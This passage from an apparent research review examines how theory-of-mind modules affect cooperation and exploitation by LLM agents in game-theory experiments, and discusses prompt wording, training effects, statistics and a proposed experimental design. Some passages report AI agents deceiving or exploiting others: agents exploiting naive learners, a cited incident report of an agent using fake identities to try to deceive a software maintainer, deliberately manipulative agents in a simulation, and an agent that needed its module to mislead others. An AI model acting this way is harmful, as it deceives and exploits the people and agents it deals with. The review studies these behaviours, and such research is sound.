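Comparing one model with and without reasoning is closer to an ablation than comparing o1-mini with Llama, but it still switches all reasoning on or off. Tewolde and colleagues also told every model to maximize its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal. GPT-4o always contributed more than 5 tokens in the earlier study, yet free-rode about 80% of the time in CoopEval's public goods game. The instruction or the lack of repetition or sanctions could explain this difference. To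 isolate social modelling, researchers would have to keep the goal and the amount of reasoning the same and vary only whether the model reasons about its partner.

### Hints in the prompt

An instruction can also tell the model how to play. In their Prisoner's Dilemma prompt, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told the models that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium and that mutual cooperation was better for both players. They acknowledge that a model may defect because it is following this statement instead of working out the answer, so they removed the statement and then changed other parts of the prompt one at a time. The table shows how often each model cooperated when asked for a one-word answer.

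| Version of the prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description, no name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves also renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Stating the equilibrium made little difference, but replacing the move names "Cooperate" and "Defect" lowered the larger models' cooperation by 42 to 64 percentage points. That drop is larger than all but one of the changes Gunal and colleagues found when they asked small models to predict their partner. A module whose instructions use the word "cooperate" could therefore change play through that word alone.

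The effect of wording varies between models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that, in a bluffing game, a new description raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. Researchers should therefore use the same description in every condition and repeat the comparison with several wordings to see whether the module's effect persists.

### Games the model already knows

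Published discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are so common that a model may repeat the usual advice instead of responding to the payoffs. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested this by swapping the consequences of the two moves, so that "defect" became the cooperative choice. The table shows how often GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a smaller open model, chose the move labelled "defect" (or Y) in the first round, before and after the swap. Each figure comes from about 20 runs.

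| Wording | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, move only | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| No name, but "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Moves called X and Y | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model adjusted for the swap. In their written reasoning, both recommended starting with "cooperate", as tit-for-tat does, although that move now harmed the other player.

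The reasoning prompt told the models to think "using Theory of Mind and planning ahead". With this prompt, GPT-4o adjusted to the swap less often than when it just gave a move if the game used the familiar words, but more often if it used X and Y. Samples of 20 are too small to be sure of either difference, but a module that makes a model write more about a famous game may also give it more chances to recall the standard answer.

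Unfamiliar games avoid much of this problem. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, six of them social dilemmas. The three models that had always cooperated in the named Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated in at most 39% of rounds in any of the six. They didn't usually play well by selfish standards either. Qwen 72B's play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama 70B's in none. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two other 2026 studies with similar results. In one, performance fell sharply when random payoffs replaced named games. In the other, models kept playing the standard strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs.

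### Cooperation that comes from training

A language model may cooperate because of its training, with or without a module, so comparing a module in one model with a baseline in another can mislead researchers. Comparisons within a single model can also mislead them. The module can only reduce cooperation if the baseline cooperates in every round, as the larger Llama and Qwen models did, and can only increase it if the baseline always defects, as recent models did in CoopEval's one-shot games. Researchers should therefore test the module where the baseline cooperates some of the time.

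Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the source of this cooperativeness inside Llama 8B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would answer if it stopped after any one of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these estimates favoured defection through the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 95% near the end and fell to 39% at the final layer. The researchers could set that probability anywhere from 0% to about 93% by fixing a single component of the model's internal activity at one layer. The late jump disappeared when the two choices were called Circle and Square instead of their usual names.

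Their evidence for this circuit has gaps. When they repeated the identification procedure on new prompts, they found a different component that gave them much less control. They tested cause and effect only in the 8B model. They also argue that the size of the final correction matches how three models play when they reason step by step. This match fails because it treats Llama 70B's distance from equilibrium of 0.00 as full cooperation, when 0 on their scale is mutual defection and 2 is full cooperation.

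The source of this tendency is also uncertain. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, attribute some of it to alignment training, the later stage that teaches a model to be helpful and harmless. They ran 1,800 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, multiplying every penalty by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling doesn't change the best reply, and their evolutionary model predicted more defection at higher stakes. Yet all three models cooperated more at the two higher levels than at the lowest, Claude by about 25 percentage points and Mistral only slightly. The language of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model, and stakes made the most difference in French.

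But the experiment did not compare models before and after alignment training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made that comparison for Llama 8B and found the cooperative tendency even stronger in the version without instruction training. They suggest that the model learned it from ordinary human writing.

### Weak baselines and repeated runs

A module can look effective because the agent plays badly without it. Gemini played badly in the inspection game, and predict-then-act prompting raised its payoff even though its predictions were worse than chance. The comparison should therefore include simple agents that do not model minds, such as one that tosses a coin and one that expects the partner's most frequent move. Simple models can be hard to beat, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun found in their bluffing game, where a single fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices at least as well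 as every equilibrium-based account they tried.

Small differences can also look more certain than they are when researchers count every move as independent evidence. Moves within a game depend on one another, because an early defection can set off many more. If each game has m moves and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent moves by a factor of

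1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose researchers record 20 games of 50 moves each, and the correlation between moves in the same game (ρ) is 0.3. The design effect is 15.7, so the 1,000 moves contain only as much information as about 64 independent ones. The same problem arises when games are repeated under identical settings. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, only one of eight significant reasoning effects remained significant when the analysis accounted for this. If the model always picks its most likely answer, repeated runs are identical and add no information. To account for correlated moves, researchers can treat the whole game as the unit of analysis, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do, or resample entire games when they estimate the margin of error.

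### Whether a good prediction shows a model of a mind

Suppose a module does improve an agent's predictions, and all these controls are in place. The agent may still be extending a pattern in its partner's moves without representing what the partner believes or wants. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to tell the two apart. In each of six rounds, 50 copies of GPT-5 saw a price p and decided whether to join a project. An agent that joined received

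θ + βN − p

where θ is its private value for the project, N is the number that joined and β sets how much each agent's payoff depends on the others. In equilibrium, an agent's choice depends on the current price and its own value, but not on earlier prices.

The researchers therefore used the same six prices in different orders. They argued that an agent that reasons about the other agents should do equally well in any order, while one that extrapolates should do better when prices move steadily. The table shows the typical gap, in number of agents, between actual and equilibrium participation.

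| Order of prices | β = 0.25, no history | β = 0.25, three past rounds shown | β = 0.75, three past rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Jumping, converging | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Jumping, diverging | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

With history, the agents came closest to equilibrium when prices rose or fell steadily, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour fits extrapolation better than reasoning about others. However, the gaps from equilibrium ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 even without history, when the order of prices should have made no difference. History helped most in one of the sequences where prices jumped, cutting the gap from 17.2 to 3.3. The analysis includes 7,800 answers, which equals 50 agents times six rounds times 26 conditions, so each condition probably ran only once.

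Another problem with the benchmark is that past rounds are irrelevant only if everyone plays the equilibrium, and the agents without history clearly did not. An agent therefore has good reason to use its partners' past behavior to predict what they will do. Learning from history is compatible with modeling other minds, and Bayesian modules are designed to learn this way.

Zhang and Sarkar compared how well models play when they are told how an opponent reasons and when they must infer it from the opponent's moves. They designed four games in which each additional step of reasoning about the opponent leads to a different best move, up to at least nine steps. When told how many steps the opponent used, three of the four models chose the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short. When the models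 had to infer the number of steps from 30 past moves, accuracy stayed at 81% or more in one game but fell below 3% in another.

In these inference trials, all four models were more accurate when they wrote about what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet, for example, was right 40% of the time with such reasoning and 19% without it. This correlation may not be causal, since the models may have written this way more often when the opponent was easy to predict.

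A better test would change what the partner knows while keeping its past behaviour the same. Suppose a partner has cooperated for 20 rounds, and the researchers then change the payoffs so that cooperation no longer benefits it. They tell the partner about the change in one version but not in the other, and the agent knows which version it is in. An agent that only extends the pattern would predict cooperation in both versions, while one that models the partner's beliefs should predict defection only from the informed partner, because the uninformed partner still believes the old payoffs apply, as in the false-belief test.

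### An experiment that could decide between the three views

The four-way comparison of modules and rewards proposed earlier could decide between the three views if it also included a placebo step and both kinds of partner. One language model would play a long Prisoner's Dilemma in twelve conditions, made up of every combination of three choices:

- The model predicts what its partner believes and will do, writes an equally long placebo text, or does neither.
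- Its objective is selfish or prosocial.
- Its partner retaliates, or is a naive learner.

The moves would have neutral labels, and the researchers would record both players' payoffs. An agent that values its partner's points half as much as its own can still prefer to defect against likely cooperators, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A safer prosocial objective would reward the agent with the lower of the two players' total scores, so that it gains nothing by getting ahead of its partner. If possible, the researchers should train the agent on each objective instead of only stating it in the prompt.

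The numbers below are invented. They show average points per round, first for the agent and then for its partner, with the usual payoffs. The last three columns show what we would expect under each view when the module replaces the placebo.

| Objective and partner | Placebo | Module, cooperation view | Module, exploitation view | Module, reward view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, retaliating | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.8, 2.8 | 2.8, 2.8 | 2.8, 2.8 |
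| Selfish, naive | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.7, 2.7 | 3.6, 0.4 | 3.6, 0.4 |
| Prosocial, retaliating | 2.3, 2.3 | 2.9, 2.9 | 2.9, 2.9 | 2.9, 2.9 |
| Prosocial, naive | 1.9, 1.9 | 2.8, 2.8 | 3.4, 0.6 | 2.8, 2.8 |

All three views predict the same results with retaliating partners, so only tests with naive partners can distinguish them. If a selfish agent with the module leaves its naive partner better off, that supports the cooperation view. If the partner loses in both the selfish and prosocial conditions, that supports the exploitation view. If it loses in the selfish condition but gains in the prosocial one, that supports the reward view.

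Comparing the placebo with the condition that has neither step shows how much of a change comes from writing more. Suppose a selfish agent and its retaliating partner each earn 1.2 points with neither step, 2.0 with the placebo and 2.1 with the module. Comparing the module only with the condition that has neither step would attribute the whole gain of 0.9 points to the module, even though the placebo by itself produces a gain of 0.8.

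If the reward view is right, the module's effect on a naive partner will change with the agent's objective. In the invented table, the module lowers the partner's score by 1.1 points when the agent is selfish and raises it by 0.9 when the agent is prosocial, a difference of 2.0. With 50 independent games in each condition and a standard deviation of 0.8 points between games, the standard error of that difference would be 0.8 × √(4/50), or about 0.23. A difference a quarter as large would still be about twice its standard error, so 600 games would be enough to detect fairly modest effects in one model.

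## How far the results carry beyond the laboratory games

Even an experiment that isolated a module's effect would show it for only one model, one game and a few kinds of partner. Outside the laboratory, an agent faces unscripted partners and tasks without payoff tables. It may also run on a newer model, and training may have given it goals that no experimenter chose.

### From scripted partners to people

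Most of the experiments pair the agent with a program that follows a fixed rule, and the results depend on the rule. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured how well a reasoning model identified its opponent's strategy, and how likely it was to choose the best move, before and after it wrote out its reasoning. Both measures rose when the opponent always cooperated, moved at random, or cooperated until the model first defected and then always defected. Against tit-for-tat, the model's beliefs clustered around two values instead of converging on one. When the model was unsure, it tended to defect.

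People also adapt to the agent, so a module can work differently with people than with programs. This seemed to happen in the burger-making game and in Colored Trails. GPT-5 did well against opponents that model their rivals, but those opponents were also programs.

Other language models are poor substitutes for people. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, against fixed strategies and one another. In the last round of the ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, after cooperating more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that learned what to expect from either model would misjudge them.

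### From payoff tables to open-ended tasks

Results may not carry over even from one small game to another. Affonso found that models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when they bargained with other models. But cooperation and bargaining demands may still be partly linked. Anthropic's larger models were the most cooperative, and in one bargaining game Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, less than OpenAI's newest models did.

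Models also tend to play worse in harder games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) rated games' complexity by how many steps of reasoning they require, how ambiguous their equilibria are and how far the players' payoffs conflict. The correlation between complexity and closeness to textbook play was −0.40 to −0.42 for dense models (which use all their parameters for every word) and −0.44 for people, but only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that already played almost perfectly. A module tested on simple games with an older model could therefore fail on harder ones because the model plays worse there, even with accurate information about its partner.

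In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) built a more open-ended test, a simplified New York City where agents talk as they travel. The 150 Blue agents try to reach their destinations, while the 100 Red agents hide their identity and try to talk Blue agents into taking routes past billboards. All started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After each simulation, the researchers labelled behaviour as desirable or undesirable and retrained both sides, so the Blue agents faced changing opponents.

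The table shows the Blue agents before retraining, in the run with the fewest billboard visits (run 8) and in the run with the most arrivals (run 10).

| Measure | Before retraining | Run 8 | Run 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Visited a billboard at any point | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Rejected Red advice to go to a billboard | 93.5% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
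| Rejected Blue advice to go somewhere safe | 88.2% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

The improvements are small. Arrivals rose by 17 agents out of 150, about twice the standard error, and run 10 was the best of nine retrained versions. Billboard visits in run 8 fell by only eight agents, which could easily be chance.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that Blue agents resist individual suggestions but give in to sustained persuasion. They report that 84.6% of the agents that at first rejected a Red suggestion still ended up at a billboard. However, about 78% of all Blue agents ended up at one across the runs, so the early rejecters were not very different from the rest. The measure also counts every visit, whatever its cause. Agents that met several Red agents visited billboards more often than those that met one (94.8% against 56.6%), but an agent that wanders for longer has more chances both to meet Red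 agents and to pass billboards. A simulation without Red agents would show how many visits happen without persuasion.

The Blue agents distinguished somewhat between advisers. Before retraining, they followed 11.8% of the safe advice from other Blue agents and 6.5% of the Red advice. By run 8, the figures were 16.9% and 6.1%. The agents may have inferred the speakers' motives or learned which phrases to distrust. Sinha and colleagues did not vary a theory-of-mind module, so the simulation cannot show what such a module would contribute. They also acknowledge that they used only Qwen3 models, that agents may have memorized where the billboards were, and that the three language models they used as judges barely agreed on how susceptible an agent was to manipulation.

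### GPT-4o across two equivalent tasks

Many of the language-model experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o applies the same understanding of minds in different situations. They ran the tests in November 2024 on a version from that May.

In the first task, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The character likes at least one of the fruits and has beliefs, which may be false, about what each container holds. GPT-4o had to predict which container the character would open in each of 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. The second task had the same structure but replaced the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other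 in 90. Each was an action film, a romance or both.

In both tasks, GPT-4o's predictions fitted a model of human reasoning better than they fitted simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. But its answers in one task often predicted its answers in the other poorly. The researchers also reversed the question, asking GPT-4o to infer what the character believed or wanted from the character's actions.

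| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |

If GPT-4o used one general model of minds, these correlations should be close to 1. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, since an 85-minute wait is not obviously equivalent to a 50-step walk. But that does not explain why GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each task. When it inferred a belief or desire from an action, it often did not predict the same action from that belief or desire.

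A module that runs on GPT-4o could therefore predict partners well in one game and badly in another that has the same payoffs but a different story. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to fail in similar ways, but they tested only GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### When the model already models its opponent

Newer reasoning models may predict what a partner will do even after researchers remove the instruction to do so, which would change what an ablation measures. The model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* had no view of its opponent before it started reasoning and formed one as it wrote. Zhang and Sarkar found that models that coped better with sophisticated opponents wrote more often that an opponent was reasoning about them.

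In a hypothetical comparison, an older model predicts 50% of its partner's moves without a module and 80% with it, while a newer one predicts 78% without it and 80% with it. Removing the module would have a large effect on the older model and almost none on the newer one, although both predict equally well with it. Modelling its partner could still influence how the newer model behaves, despite the small effect.

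Researchers could change what the model can learn about its partner while leaving the model and its reasoning alone. In one group, the model would see its partner's real past moves, and in another it would see moves from a different partner. Any difference in payoffs between the groups would then come from information about the particular partner. Forbidding the model to reason would prevent much of its modelling of the partner, but would also prevent it from working out the payoffs.

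Newer models may also act on their beliefs more reliably. When Zhang and Sarkar told models how many steps ahead an opponent reasoned, the models' moves closely matched their stated beliefs at almost every depth. The older models that Riemer and colleagues tested often failed to act on their own correct predictions, but they were playing different games.

The same module can also have different effects on different models. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared 25 agent configurations in guessing games. Adding human-inspired structure could make the agents play more like people, but adding more of it did not reliably help, and the benefit depended on the underlying model.

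### Differences between model families

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, ICML 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Model families differed markedly in how readily they forgave defections and exploited partners in repeated games, and they responded in opposite ways to the same instruction about "rationality". A module whose prompt asks for a rational reply could therefore make one model more cooperative and another less so.

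One possible reason is that "rational" has no single meaning when two players think alike. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, suppose the partner's move matches the agent's with probability m. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the partner will do, its expected payoff is 3m from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, from defecting. Cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. On another common view of rationality, the agent should defect whatever m is, because its choice does not cause the partner's.

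Earlier work, including *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), studied how models behave when they play against themselves. Za and colleagues found that models' cooperation is affected by whether the other player's choices are correlated with their own. Models cooperated just as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy of themselves, so identity itself did not seem to matter.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* complicates this explanation. It told models how similar another agent was to them, and also found that models responded very differently from one another. But the choice of questions used to calculate the similarity score made little or no difference. A model that carefully estimated m should give more weight to similarity on questions that resemble the game, so some models may instead be responding to the word "similar".

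Models from the same company can behave very differently. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared six models in Rock, Paper, Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma and found consistent strategic "signatures" within families. Affonso tested more models over several generations and found large changes between generations. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, which fits the contrast that Payne and Alloui-Cros found between the same two models. The order is reversed in their successors, with GPT-5 Mini at 6.3% and Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8%. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

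Researchers therefore need to test each version separately. They can start with a method from Za and colleagues that uses a model's choices in only 5 to 10 scenarios to predict its choices in others. The method explained about half of the variation on average (an R² of 0.51) and at most 70%, so it cannot replace testing an agent in the setting where people will use it.

### From assigned goals to goals acquired in training

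In most of the experiments, the researchers set the agent's goal through a reward or an instruction. A language model also has tendencies from earlier training that may conflict with its instructions or fill in what they leave out. Affonso suggests that Claude's cooperation in the final round may reflect a value it holds for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may simply not apply the reasoning that defection in the last round can't be punished later.

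This uncertainty makes the reward view harder to test, because when a model's goal is unknown, almost any behaviour can be explained afterwards by a suitable goal. Researchers could measure the goal first, using choices where the partner has no move to predict. Suppose a model gives up 1 point so that its partner gets 3, but not so that its partner gets 2. In the earlier notation, its weight w on its partner's points is between 1/3 and 1/2. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it should then cooperate with a partner whose chance of cooperating is below 25% and defect against one whose chance is above 67%. If a module that predicts the partner's choices more accurately changes the model's play in this way, the reward view will have predicted the result in advance. But if a model's generosity varies from game to game, no single weight will describe it.

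The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity test with live internet access in which an agent used fake identities to try to deceive a software maintainer, without being told to deceive anyone. The incident shows that agents can attempt deception outside games, but it does not show whether modelling other minds caused the attempt, because the institute did not vary a theory-of-mind module.

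### Which findings researchers have repeated

The table lists findings that more than one study supports, and where each remains uncertain.

| Finding | Where it has appeared | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that shape their partners' learning can exploit naive learners | Reinforcement learners and Gemma 2, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games | Whether it works on people |
| Selfish agents that take account of how partners learn can come to cooperate | Several learning methods and social dilemmas | How much depends on the partners they train with |
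| Language models can predict a partner correctly and still reply badly | GPT-4 and several open models, in at least three games | How common this is in current models |
| Modelling a partner helps when both want the same outcome | Simulated kitchens and grid tasks, and a cooking game with people | Why another study with people found no gain in team scores |
| Models from different companies cooperate at different rates | Payne and Alloui-Cros, Affonso and Za and colleagues | Whether the differences last from one version to the next |

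Several other results rest on one study each. Akata and colleagues tested predict-then-act prompting in repeated games with people, using one model. Lim and colleagues found that a module raised the scores of teams that included a person. Wang and colleagues found that recursive contemplation helped Avalon's good side more than its evil side. Yan and colleagues found that an agent could help others without its module but needed it to mislead them.
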